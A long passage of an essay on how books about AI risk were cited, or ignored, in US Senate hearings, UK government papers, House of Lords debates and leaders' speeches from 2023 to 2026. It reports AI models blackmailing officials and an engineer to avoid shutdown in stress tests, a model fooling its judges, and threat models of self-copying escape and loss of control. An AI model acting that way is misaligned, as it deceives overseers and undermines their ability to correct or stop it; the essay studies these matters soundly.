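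Blumenthal may have seen only the one sentence. He may also have wanted to discuss the loss of jobs, which he had already called perhaps "the biggest nightmare" in his opening remarks.

Altman didn't correct Blumenthal. He said that the effect on jobs was hard to predict, that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", and that it would automate some jobs and create better ones. Montgomery also talked about jobs. Marcus then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what his worst fear was. When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways. He added, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

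Altman therefore had two chances to explain his own sentence, and he didn't mention extinction either time. He had an obvious reason to be careful, since the senators might soon regulate his company. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) begins with OpenAI's founding belief that safe AI "offers tremendous possibilities for humanity". Near the end of the hearing, he said it had been right to spend most of the time on current risks, but that senators should also discuss more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal, who had spoken with him privately, agreed that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated.

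### What the senators raised in May

Nobody who spoke at the May hearing mentioned Bostrom or any of the five books. A count from the transcript gives an idea of what the thirteen senators who took part talked about instead.

| Subject | Senators who raised it |
|---|---|
| Social media | 9 |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear power, as a comparison | 6 |
| Something they or their staff had made with an AI system | 4 |
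| A statement a company or its head had made elsewhere | 4 |
| The pause letter or a pause in development | 3 |
| AI as a threat to everyone's life | 2 |
| Any of the five books | 0 |

Most of the nine who mentioned social media described it as a mistake they didn't want to repeat. Several blamed Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The comparison suited a committee that had spent years on harm to children online, and senators could make it without a theory of what goals a machine might have. It also led them to expect that companies would make money from a harmful product while Congress did nothing. A machine that resists correction is a different problem, and a right to sue the company would help much less if nobody could stop the machine.

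The senators had also been trying out the technology. Amy Klobuchar's office asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and its answer directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Mazie Hirono's staff had an AI system write a speech in her style about a Supreme Court decision, and she thought it was really good. Five minutes with a chatbot could show a senator that it might mislead voters, but not that a more capable successor might have reasons to resist being switched off.

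Nearly all the texts people cited were recent. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, cited a paper posted about a month earlier, which found that language models could predict public opinion from the media people consumed. Marcus cited a *Wall Street Journal* article from a few days before about a chatbot that altered its users' political beliefs, and mentioned a manuscript on "counterfeit people" that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had sent him the previous night. The main exception was Hawley's reference to Carl Jung, whom he credited with the view that humanity's technical ability had far outpaced its moral ability.

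John Kennedy came closer to the books' subject than most. He asked the witnesses to assume that the AI community had a "berserk wing" that might, intentionally or not, use AI to "kill all of us and hurt us the entire time that we are dying". He then asked for two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed an agency to license powerful systems, a set of safety tests and independent audits. One test he mentioned was whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Bostrom had explained why a machine might make backup copies of itself, but Altman said OpenAI had already used this test and didn't explain why a model would try to escape.

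Hawley described the pause letter as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders to halt any further AI development for six months. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed by then and that the letter applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. He said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", as a way to draw attention to the problem. Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length, Blumenthal warned that adversaries would keep developing AI, and Cory Booker said nobody was pausing. None of them discussed the research that the letter had cited as grounds for a pause.

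Marcus also told the senators why he had moved from technical questions to policy. He had expected Microsoft to withdraw the Sydney chatbot after Kevin Roose's article about it, as Meta had withdrawn a troubled system. Microsoft kept it available, and in mid-February Marcus largely stopped writing about the technical side of AI. Like Hinton and Bengio, he attributed his change of direction to a recent event.

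A search of the whole printed record can be misleading, because senators can add documents that nobody reads aloud. Blumenthal added a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute and a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy that takes up more than 1,200 pages. A book title in those documents would not show that a senator had read the book.

### *Human Compatible* before the Senate

Russell testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), Blumenthal introduces Russell with his degrees and posts but doesn't mention *Human Compatible*. (A search for the title will still find something, because Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI.)

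Much of Russell's opening statement comes from the book. He described "the so-called King Midas problem" of machines with badly specified objectives, and illustrated it with social media algorithms that learned to manipulate people to get more clicks. He cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning, also in the book, that people should expect machines to take control. He then compared humanity's response to Turing with an automatic reply, telling aliens who have emailed to say they are on their way that humanity is "currently out of the office". The joke ends there in the book, but in July Russell added that humanity was now back in the office and had read the email.

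He also told the senators that general-purpose AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. The figure in *Human Compatible* is $13.5 quadrillion, and the reasoning behind it is fairly simple. If AI gave everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living by the norms of a rich country, world output would rise about tenfold, from roughly $75 trillion a year to $750 trillion. Valuing the extra income as a permanent stream, with a discount rate of 5%, gives

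$675 trillion / 0.05 = $13,500 trillion

A lower discount rate would give a much larger figure, and income might not rise all at once. But Russell only needed the number to be enormous, because he was explaining why companies would keep developing AI. He called it a huge magnet pulling the field forward.

Russell's main new argument was about large language models. In *Human Compatible*, the problem is usually that designers give a machine the wrong objective. With language models, Russell told the senators, "we don't even know what their objectives are", because the systems learn to imitate humans and probably absorb human goals in the process. The Midas story is a poorer guide to this problem because Midas knew what he had wished for.

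Russell's proposals for legislation were also more specific than his theory. He wanted a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill, which he had already supported in the book. He asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Companies would have to recall any system that broke the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, and could not bring it back until they had shown it would never do so again. He thought the threat of going out of business would make companies understand their systems or redesign them. No government agency could match the companies' spending, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month for start-ups working on general AI.

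His opening statement left out the book's own remedy, a machine that is uncertain about what people want and therefore has a reason to accept correction. He proposed a kill switch instead, and said only that researchers would eventually develop AI that is "provably safe and beneficial". Much of his research concerns the conditions under which a machine would not disable such a switch. The proposal is consistent with that research, since the systems of 2023 were probably too weak to stop anyone from using the switch, but the opening statement did not explain why a switch might one day fail.

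### What Blumenthal repeated

Senator Blumenthal repeated a joke of Russell's as soon as the questions began, minutes after Russell had told it. He said Congress had to be "back in the office to answer that email" and that the email was really a siren. The joke came from Russell's book, which neither of them mentioned.

Blumenthal also read out Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark from Russell's written testimony. Russell tells the story as a warning, because Leo Szilard quickly proved Rutherford wrong. Blumenthal left Szilard out and took the story as proof that people can do what others consider impossible. He added the Moon landing and the Manhattan Project, and remarked that Robert Oppenheimer's name was everywhere in print; Christopher Nolan's film about Oppenheimer had opened four days earlier. He concluded that Congress, too, could do big things.

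His view of the danger had changed since May, or at least he expressed it differently. At the first hearing he had linked a sentence about the end of humanity to jobs. In July he spoke of "potentially even human extinction" and said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs". The extinction statement had appeared between the two hearings, and he said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced the public's fears.

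He also warned of an AI device that is "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". The idea is close to Russell's coffee robot, but Russell's point was that nobody has to program the resistance.

Blumenthal was less careful with dates. Amodei had warned that within two to three years AI might be able to supply every missing step in making a biological weapon. He based this on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Bengio had said that human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. Blumenthal then claimed that all the witnesses agreed superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei answered that the risks from truly autonomous models would probably come later than the biological ones, though perhaps not much later, and Bengio repeated that it could take a couple of decades. Newspapers had combined survey results in much the same way that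 spring.

Witnesses also changed each other's words. Bengio reminded the senators that, as Altman had told them, if the technology goes wrong "it could go terribly wrong". Altman had said "quite wrong" in May, after Marcus remarked that Altman had never named his worst fear. Bengio was repeating that vague answer, not the much blunter sentence from 2015.

Russell had come to talk about keeping control of machines more powerful than people, but the other senators often asked about different things. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, Taiwan's chip factories, and contractors in Kenya. According to an article in the *Wall Street Journal*, the contractors had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual text during ChatGPT's development. Klobuchar asked about fake election videos and callers who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money. Marsha Blackburn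 spoke up for musicians in Tennessee and asked Russell how they would make a living. He said he wasn't really an expert on copyright and suggested a colleague.

### From a press briefing to a "doomsday" forum

Yudkowsky's warning came up at the White House before either hearing. On 30 March, the day after *TIME* published his essay, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted its prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" to the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. There was laughter, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery before describing the government's existing work on AI. Doocy identified the expert's institute but gave only the essay's conclusion, without the reasoning, and Jean-Pierre could answer without discussing either.

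By December the Senate was treating the subject more seriously. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had organised a series of closed meetings between senators and outside experts. The one on 6 December was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and the experts included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's institute. By then the word "alignment" was so common that its use in the title can't be traced to Christian's book.

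In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell says he drew in part on what he had submitted in July, and the two texts begin almost identically. In the July version, which his centre published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he introduces himself as an AI researcher with over 40 years of experience and then asks how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are. He had posed the same question in *Human Compatible* as the gorilla problem, but here he leaves out the comparison with gorillas.

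An expert who has prepared such a text can easily submit it again, and it gives a Senate office a short account of the argument without anyone having to read the book. The experts' statements are public, but the discussion took place in private, so the statements don't show which arguments the senators repeated.

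## 2023 in Britain, the European Union and the United Nations: debates, briefings and the summit papers

Officials in Britain and at the United Nations were using some of the books' vocabulary before ChatGPT existed. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. The sentence cites no book or author, and its wording doesn't help to trace its source, because researchers usually write "misaligned" or "unaligned", while "non-aligned" is a diplomatic term for countries that took neither side in the Cold War.

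Toby Ord gave evidence to a House of Lords committee that reported on extreme risks in December 2021. His evidence is hard to separate from his book, because *The Precipice* puts risks as different as asteroids and AI on one scale, and a committee on extreme risks has to make the same kind of comparison.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for international cooperation, in the same month as the British strategy. He called for work on "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" and for regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". Bostrom, Ord and Christian had all helped to spread the words "existential" and "aligned", but the plan may not have taken them from their books. Politicians had been calling climate change an existential threat for years, and companies routinely describe what they do as aligned with their values.

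All of this happened about a year or more before ChatGPT came out, so its release can't explain it. But it doesn't seem to have changed what ministers said in public. A House of Lords Library briefing for peers (2023) cites a June 2023 *Guardian* article that described a "change of tone" among ministers, from talking mostly about the benefits of AI to talking about its risks.

### One book in 279 notes

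By October 2023 officials had to write about the danger at length. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper for the summit at Bletchley Park, covers the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The online version, last updated in April 2025, has 279 notes. Of these, the chapter on risks has 56 about deliberate misuse, 40 about harms to society such as bias and lost jobs, and 32 about loss of control. Most of the rest are about what the systems can do and why they are hard to make safe.

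Of the five books, only *Superintelligence* appears, and only once. Note 269 cites chapter 7 in support of the claim that many unintended goals "would be advanced by reducing human control". This idea is known as instrumental convergence, though the term isn't used. The officials also cite Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and a book by Nina Schick on deepfakes, so they weren't avoiding books for general readers.

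Searching the notes for the books' titles would give a different answer, because some matches are to other works. "Precipice" appears at note 148, but in the title of a 2016 paper about AI races that Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. "The Alignment Problem" appears twice, both times in the title of Richard Ngo's paper on deep learning. The second match for "Superintelligence", at note 97, is a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who disagreed with Bostrom's picture of a single powerful agent.

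The 32 notes on loss of control contain 43 references, counting a work twice if it appears in two notes. Two of the notes contain only comments.

| Kind of source | References | Dated 2022 or 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers and technical reports | 21 | 16 |
| News and magazine articles | 8 | 4 |
| Essays, blog posts and other web pages | 7 | 1 |
| Official documents and testimony | 3 | 3 |
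| A public statement, a talk and a company survey | 3 | 3 |
| Books | 1 | 0 |

Nearly two-thirds of the references are from 2022 or 2023, and *Superintelligence* is the oldest dated source by three years. (Three of the web pages have no date in the notes.) The note right after it cites Ngo's paper and Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which both cite *Superintelligence*. Counting notes therefore understates how much of the reasoning goes back to Bostrom.

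### What the officials needed Bostrom for

The argument in the passage that cites Bostrom has four steps. First, nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI system has the goals its developers intended. Second, researchers have already seen systems pursue unintended goals in the lab. Third, many such goals would be easier to reach if people had less control. Fourth, a future system that consistently pursued one of these goals might therefore act to reduce human control without being told to.

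Papers and reports support the first and fourth steps, and research papers and company blog posts support the second. Only the third relies on a book. That step depends most on pure reasoning, so there was less experimental work to cite.

The officials left out most of the rest of Bostrom's argument, including the intelligence explosion and the single project that outruns its rivals, the parts specialists had disputed most. They wrote that a system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so when people try to stop it, and that existing systems were not yet capable enough to pose significant risks. This is easier to defend than Bostrom's version because it claims much less. The officials listed the conditions for such a risk without judging how likely it was.

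The UK government's paper also describes a slower route to loss of control, in which organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, and taking those decisions back becomes harder. Note 262 cites two descriptions of this, Christiano's 2019 essay and a later forum essay about many AI systems failing together. Christiano was also one of the eight outside experts who reviewed the paper, along with Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype. He could therefore have influenced the text through both his essay and his review, although the government says the panel only provided comments.

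Some passages resemble the books without citing them. In the section on bias, the officials write that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system is doing something its developers did not intend. Christian built his book on that idea. Government papers don't often connect bias and alignment so directly, and somebody involved may well have known his book. But by 2023 many researchers used "alignment" this broadly, and the term has the same broad sense in the paper's glossary.

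Like Russell, the officials name recommendation algorithms as misaligned systems already in use, but they support this with a 2021 study of extremist content. Their examples of goals going wrong come from research papers. In one, an AI meant to grasp a ball learned to put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Christian tells a similar story about a racing boat, but officials could cite the researchers directly.

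### Figures and experts in the discussion paper

The paper gives no probability of catastrophe. The officials cite the 2022 AI Impacts survey only on when human-level AI might arrive, and they note that critics had objected to its 17% response rate. They don't repeat the survey's figures of 5%, 10% and 48%, which newspapers had been printing since March. Reporters had mostly quoted the survey on extinction rather than on dates.

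The paper did make one borrowed figure less precise. It says that forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research effort sometimes give human-level AI a greater than 10% chance by 2035, and cites a post in Karnofsky's blog series. Karnofsky's date was 2036, and he meant AI that could automate scientific research, which is not quite the same as human-level AI. The difference wouldn't change anyone's decision, but it shows that a figure can lose its definition even in a paper with 279 notes.

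The officials also give the opposite view, that many researchers expect nothing of the kind within twenty years and don't consider it a concern, citing a 2022 survey of people who work on language and AI. They could have cited the same survey for the other side, since 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

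The officials showed that experts were worried by citing people rather than arguments. Note 249 names Hinton and Bengio, calls them the two most cited computer scientists of all time, and quotes the extinction statement. Note 272, on the view that loss of control is the default result of how companies develop AI, cites a 2023 news report about Russell instead of *Human Compatible*, where he sets out his reasons. The officials only needed to show that some researchers believe this, and a news report was enough for that and is also free to read online.

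The paper qualifies nearly everything it says about loss of control. The likelihood of losing control "remains controversial", experts "significantly disagree" about systems that would seize influence, and the catastrophic version is "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The paper cites *Superintelligence* once and an article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna against "end-of-humanity hype" twice. The words "extinction" and "existential" appear only in the notes. The first page makes clear that the paper is not government policy, so anyone who cites it as Britain's official endorsement of Bostrom is misreading it.

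However, the paper's hedging leaves the extent of the disagreement unclear. According to the paper, "many experts" think the likelihood is very low and "many experts" think it a real possibility. Both can be true, but a minister who reads both still won't know whether the dispute is between one in ten and one in twenty or between one in ten and one in a million. Ord gave numbers in *The Precipice* to avoid this ambiguity.

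The main text also does not use the word "superintelligence". A brief on the summit from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, did use Bostrom's definition of it. A definition is probably the easiest part of his book to reuse, because a writer can adopt it without taking a position on whether such a machine is possible or dangerous.

### Annex A and the threat nobody could rule out

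The discussion paper came with *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the UK's Government Office for Science wrote after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The annex does use the word "existential". *Future risks of frontier AI* found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could pose an existential threat, although many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and be able to avoid being switched off.

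A person who accepts Ord's 1 in 10 could agree that the risk can't be ruled out, and so could a person who thinks the odds are one in a million. The three conditions are more informative, because researchers could test or governments could prevent each of them. They concern what a system is able to do, and don't address why a machine would want to stay switched on, which Russell's coffee robot explains.

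The paper also suggested that concentrating on AGI might not be productive. A model can cause serious harm without matching people at everything, and one that far surpasses them at some tasks may lag behind at others. Bostrom and Russell start instead by asking what happens once machines surpass people in general intelligence. The paper's approach suited officials better, because they could ask whether a particular model helps to write malware but could hardly ask whether it is nearly a superintelligence.

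They reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The experts they spoke to expected the first AGI as early as 2025, as late as 2070, or never. They warned that such surveys can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias, and gave policymakers five scenarios for 2030 instead of a forecast.

The annex also stated that many of the experts who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. Because a reputation for powerful models attracts investment, it added, such incentives were highly likely to affect what industry figures said. The discussion paper, in contrast, cited the concern of signatories including the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that loss of control deserves attention. The two papers were meant to be read together, but the annex gave readers a reason to discount part of the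 evidence in note 249. That reason applied much less to Hinton, who had left Google, or Bengio, who worked at a university.

### What 28 peers mentioned in July

The House of Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July, three months before these papers came out. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, opened the debate. Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament, has speeches by 28 peers. The counts below come from that transcript.

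| What they mentioned | Peers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT by name | 11 |
| "Existential", "extinct" or "extinction" | 11 |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear regulation, as a comparison | 5 |
| The June 2023 report on AI by Tony Blair and William Hague | 5 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 3 |
| The pause letter | 2 |
| A book on another subject | 2 |
| The extinction statement, in its own words | 1 |
| An author of any of the five books | 1 |
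| Any of the five books | 0 |

Peers named two books: Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* and *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which the Bishop of Oxford mentioned. Nobody mentioned paperclips, King Midas, gorillas or a robot fetching coffee. Two peers instead discussed the regulation of human embryo research, which Britain had worked out decades earlier. One of them, Lord Harries, had helped to oversee it. Like the American senators who kept returning to social media, they drew on something their own institution had dealt with.

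Nearly all the references to the specialist literature came in one speech, by Lord Fairfax. He devoted his five minutes to extinction and thanked "a brilliant young AI researcher at Cambridge", whom he did not name. He quoted Bostrom on the need for AI developers and safety researchers to be on the same side, but didn't say where Bostrom had written it. He also cited Yudkowsky's view that all humanity could do was die with dignity, cited a prediction by Ngo, and read out the extinction statement. No other speaker cited Bostrom, Bengio, Ngo, Yudkowsky or the statement.

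Fairfax also asked whether the peers would board an aeroplane if the engineers who designed it gave it a 5% chance of crashing. Harari, Harris and Raskin had used this comparison in their essay in March, four months earlier, but in their version half the engineers gave a 10% chance. Fairfax called it a "well-known question" and credited nobody. The 5% may come from the median in the same survey, or he may have misremembered the number.

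Ravensdale defined superintelligence as something that "far exceeds human intellectual capabilities in every area", which is close to Bostrom's wording. He compared it to Hernán Cortés's arrival in Mexico in 1519, saying that a few hundred men conquered an empire of millions "within months". The conquest actually took about two years, and Cortés had help from many thousands of local allies and from smallpox. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had used Cortés in a 2020 LessWrong essay about how an AI might take over, but the story is famous and Ravensdale could easily have thought of the comparison himself.

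Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had published *Our Final Century*, a book about threats to civilisation, eleven years before *Superintelligence*. He worried less about a takeover by superintelligent machines, which he called a science-fiction scenario, than about dependence on networks whose failure could bring down the electricity grid or the internet. Baroness Stowell, who chaired a committee about to study large language models, warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from current risks.

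Viscount Camrose, the minister who replied, mentioned superintelligence among the risks that are difficult to measure. He gave a general answer to Fairfax, whose speech was the only one with specialist sources. He said the government's planned work on monitoring AI would cover existential risks, and noted the "stark warnings from AI pioneers", adding "however uncertain they may be".

### The briefing, and a chatbot's definition

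Some of the peers' material came from the briefing the House of Lords Library had prepared for this debate, rather than from a book. Readers can check who used the briefing by comparing its text with the speeches.

The briefing reproduces a list of fifteen risks from an article by the futurist Bernard Marr on the *Forbes* website. The list starts with a lack of transparency and ends with existential risks. In the debate, Lord Bilimoria went through all fifteen in the same order without naming Marr or the briefing. He might have taken the list from the *Forbes* article itself, but he also repeated the briefing's list of benefits from the European Parliament, its reference to Google's chief executive and its sentence from the National AI Strategy about the "fastest growing deep technology in the world". Neither the briefing nor Bilimoria used the strategy's sentence about non-aligned AGI.

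Lord St John seems to have used words written by ChatGPT to reassure the House of Lords about AI. The Library had asked ChatGPT to define the main forms of AI and printed the answer in its briefing as an example of what the system could do. The answer said that general AI "remains a theoretical concept and has not yet been achieved". St John used the same words about general AI when he told the House that he saw no existential threat while the focus was on narrow AI. He may have got them by asking ChatGPT himself, but other phrases in his speech also match the briefing.

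Just before that, St John had said he was alarmed to learn, from Harris and Raskin's podcast "The AI Dilemma" the previous day, that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from an inability to control AI. His version is closer to the survey than the one in their essay with Harari, because the median of 10% did come from the question about losing control. But he left out disempowerment and, like the essay, exaggerated the respondents' standing. He then said he didn't share "that alarmist approach", which shows that someone can repeat a figure without being persuaded by its source.

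The briefing names none of the books on AI risk and doesn't mention Hinton or the extinction statement. It leaves out the books because the Library limited it to reports published since the beginning of 2023 and referred readers to an older briefing for earlier work. As a result, a peer who relied on it would learn about the pause letter but not about any of the research behind the letter.

Lord Skidelsky, an economic historian, read out the letter's opening claim that AI with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". He left out the rest of the sentence, which mentions extensive research and is where the note citing four of the five books appears. He also described the letter as a call for a pause on systems more powerful than ChatGPT, but the letter's threshold was GPT-4.

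### Russell on weapons

No one in the July debate named Stuart Russell, though four of the speakers had listened to him less than six weeks earlier. The name "Russell" came up only in references to the Russell Group of universities and the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued against nuclear weapons.

On 15 June Russell gave evidence by video link to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons. The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists Lord Fairfax, Lord Browne, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Houghton among those present. The chairman, Lord Lisvane, began by saying that the committee knew Russell's public views on AI and its hazards, then asked about British policy on weapons. Russell referred to his Reith Lectures, one of which had been about AI in weapons.

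Russell's main argument did not depend on superintelligence. An autonomous weapon can find and attack a person without a human operator, so a small group could launch as many as it could afford. He imagined that small ones might eventually cost no more than a landmine, which he put at about £6. A million would then cost £6 million, and he thought they could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb. They would also be more useful to an attacker, who could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity and would leave no radioactive wasteland. The price is the weakest part of the argument, since a landmine doesn't have to fly or recognise people, but many governments and some armed groups could afford the weapons even at a hundred times that price.

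Russell also criticised the British government's definition of autonomous weapons. Britain said it would never use them, but defined them as machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent". It called most of the weapons that other countries considered autonomous "automated". Russell said that this amounted to promising not to use weapons that might never exist. He wanted a treaty to stop mass production, including a rule that the firing circuits of human-piloted weapons must be physically separate from any onboard computer, so that nobody could make the weapons autonomous by changing the software.

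The Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee questioned Russell, who wrote one of the best-known books on losing control of AI, about drones, factories and the laws of war. These questions were within its remit, and he had worked on them since about 2014. But the session shows that an author's appearance in Parliament reveals little about how his book was used. Fairfax heard Russell in June, but when he talked about extinction in July, the people he named were Bostrom, Hinton, Bengio, Ngo and Yudkowsky.

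### Leaders quote one sentence

Heads of government and international bodies had even less time than the peers, and they used the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in full to the European Parliament on 13 September, in her annual State of the Union speech. She attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts, then proposed an international panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change.

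Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence on 26 October in a speech about the risks of AI. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of AI "sometimes referred to as super intelligence", but that people didn't need to lose sleep over it. The speech used less cautious vocabulary than his own government's discussion paper, which puts the sentence about extinction in a note.

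The statement suited speeches like these because the people who built the systems had signed it, which gave it authority without further explanation. A leader who quoted Bostrom would have had to explain who he was and then why a machine might act to reduce human control.

Guterres had responded sooner than either of them, but less precisely. On 12 June, thirteen days after the statement appeared, he told reporters that the loudest alarm came from the developers themselves, and that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat to humanity "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The statement had called for AI risk to be a priority alongside nuclear war, but Guterres, like the newspaper headline about nuclear wars, described the two risks as equal. He was more careful in July, when Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, and said that AI's own creators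 had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks".

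## 2024 to 2026: the texts and words that officials and reporters use now

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether advanced AI could stay safe and controllable. Lord Fairfax, who had cited nearly all the specialist sources in the July 2023 debate, opened the 2026 debate. In his question he quoted the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who had warned in October 2025 of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Thirteen peers spoke, including the minister, compared with 28 in 2023. The 2026 counts below come from the Hansard text on the website Westminster Brief.

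| What they mentioned | July 2023 (28 peers) | January 2026 (13 peers) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT by name | 11 | 0 |
| "Existential", "extinct" or "extinction" | 11 | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear regulation, as a comparison | 5 | 1 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 3 | 2 |
| The pause letter | 2 | 1 |
| The extinction statement, in its own words | 1 | 2 |
| An author of any of the five books | 1 | 1 |
| Any of the five books | 0 | 0 |

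Most of these differences could be chance, because so few people spoke in 2026. The lack of any mention of ChatGPT probably isn't, but the question was also narrower this time, and a chatbot that people have used for three years no longer needs explaining. Seven of the thirteen said "superintelligence" or "superintelligent".

The two open letters of 2023 have stayed in use more than the books have. More than two and a half years after the extinction statement was published, one peer said that hundreds of experts had "recently" signed it. The same peer also read out the pause letter's claim about "profound risks to society and humanity" and, like Lord Skidelsky in 2023, stopped before the note that cites the books.

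### Company executives instead of books

Six of the thirteen speakers mentioned the AI company Anthropic, and four of them cited its leaders. Fairfax said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Amodei had given that range in a 2023 podcast, but for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which people might survive. Fairfax quoted the figure without its original definition, as people had done with survey figures in 2023.

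Another peer said, "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried." Nobody in the debate mentioned the commercial interests that the British government's annex had warned about in 2023.

The only book on computers that anyone named was *The Silicon Idol* (1984), published thirty years before *Superintelligence*. Fairfax said that reading it had given him a lifelong interest in the subject and that he had spoken about his concerns in the Lords in his twenties. This is unusually direct evidence that a book influenced a politician. He also said that AI systems would not let people pull the plug. He used the film *Ex Machina* to illustrate this but did not explain why a machine would resist being switched off.

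Lord Clement-Jones came closest to citing one of the five books. He credited Stuart Russell with the problem of keeping power over entities more powerful than people, and with the out-of-office joke that Russell had told both in *Human Compatible* and to the US Senate, but he didn't mention the book. He also credited Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, with the "containment problem", the main idea of Suleyman's 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, without giving its title.

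### Who helped with the speeches

In 2023 Fairfax thanked an unnamed young researcher at Cambridge. In 2026 he thanked ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech. He then asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international agreement against it. Another peer credited ControlAI's briefings for the claim that no technical solution was in sight.

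ControlAI's help fits the idea of a subsidy much better than a book does. ControlAI wants a particular law, chooses which legislators to help and does some of their work for them. Fairfax had held his opinions for decades, so the help probably didn't change his mind, but Hall and Deardorff's model doesn't require lobbying to change minds.

Some of the borrowing is visible in the wording. One peer quoted a briefing in which the Institution of Engineering and Technology said that AI risk assessments should cover financial, societal, reputational and mental health harms as well as physical ones. Clement-Jones asked for a definition of safety that added the same four harms in the same order. He credited the institution for some survey results but not for the list.

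### A briefing with nothing from 2014 to 2022

The House of Lords Library again prepared a briefing for the debate. Its 2023 briefing covered AI in general. The later briefing is about autonomous systems and loss of control, so the literature on AI risk is much more relevant to it, but none of its 44 notes cites Bostrom, Russell, Ord, Tegmark or Christian.

Ten notes cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led for the 30 countries that attended the Bletchley Park summit. All ten are among the first eighteen, where the Library explains what loss of control is and how likely it might be. Three of those eighteen cite the British government's 2023 annex. The only text cited from before 2023 is a lecture by Turing, in which he said he expected machines to take control eventually. The five books, all published between that lecture and 2023, are not cited.

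This time it had no rule against older reports. A civil servant or librarian who has a recent survey of the evidence that governments commissioned from a large group of experts has little reason to go back to a philosopher's book from 2014. Some of the books' reasoning may still appear at second hand, as it did in the 2023 discussion paper.

The Library cites an experiment to show how a harmless goal can lead to harm, and doesn't repeat the argument for which the 2023 discussion paper cited *Superintelligence*. In the experiment, researchers gave AI models ordinary business goals in a made-up company, and some of the models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. In the debate, one peer described a similar case, in which an Anthropic system tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down.

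Tests of real systems are better evidence than an imagined robot that fetches coffee, because researchers observed the behaviour. But these were stress tests, designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they show that models *can* behave this way but reveal little about how often they would in normal use. They also don't establish Bostrom and Russell's claim that nearly any goal would give a system a reason to resist. The Library itself reports that experts agree current systems can't undermine human control.

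### The newer texts

Of the texts published since 2023, the *International AI Safety Report* has the clearest official use, which is unsurprising because governments asked for it. But none of the thirteen peers mentioned it, although their briefing cited it ten times.

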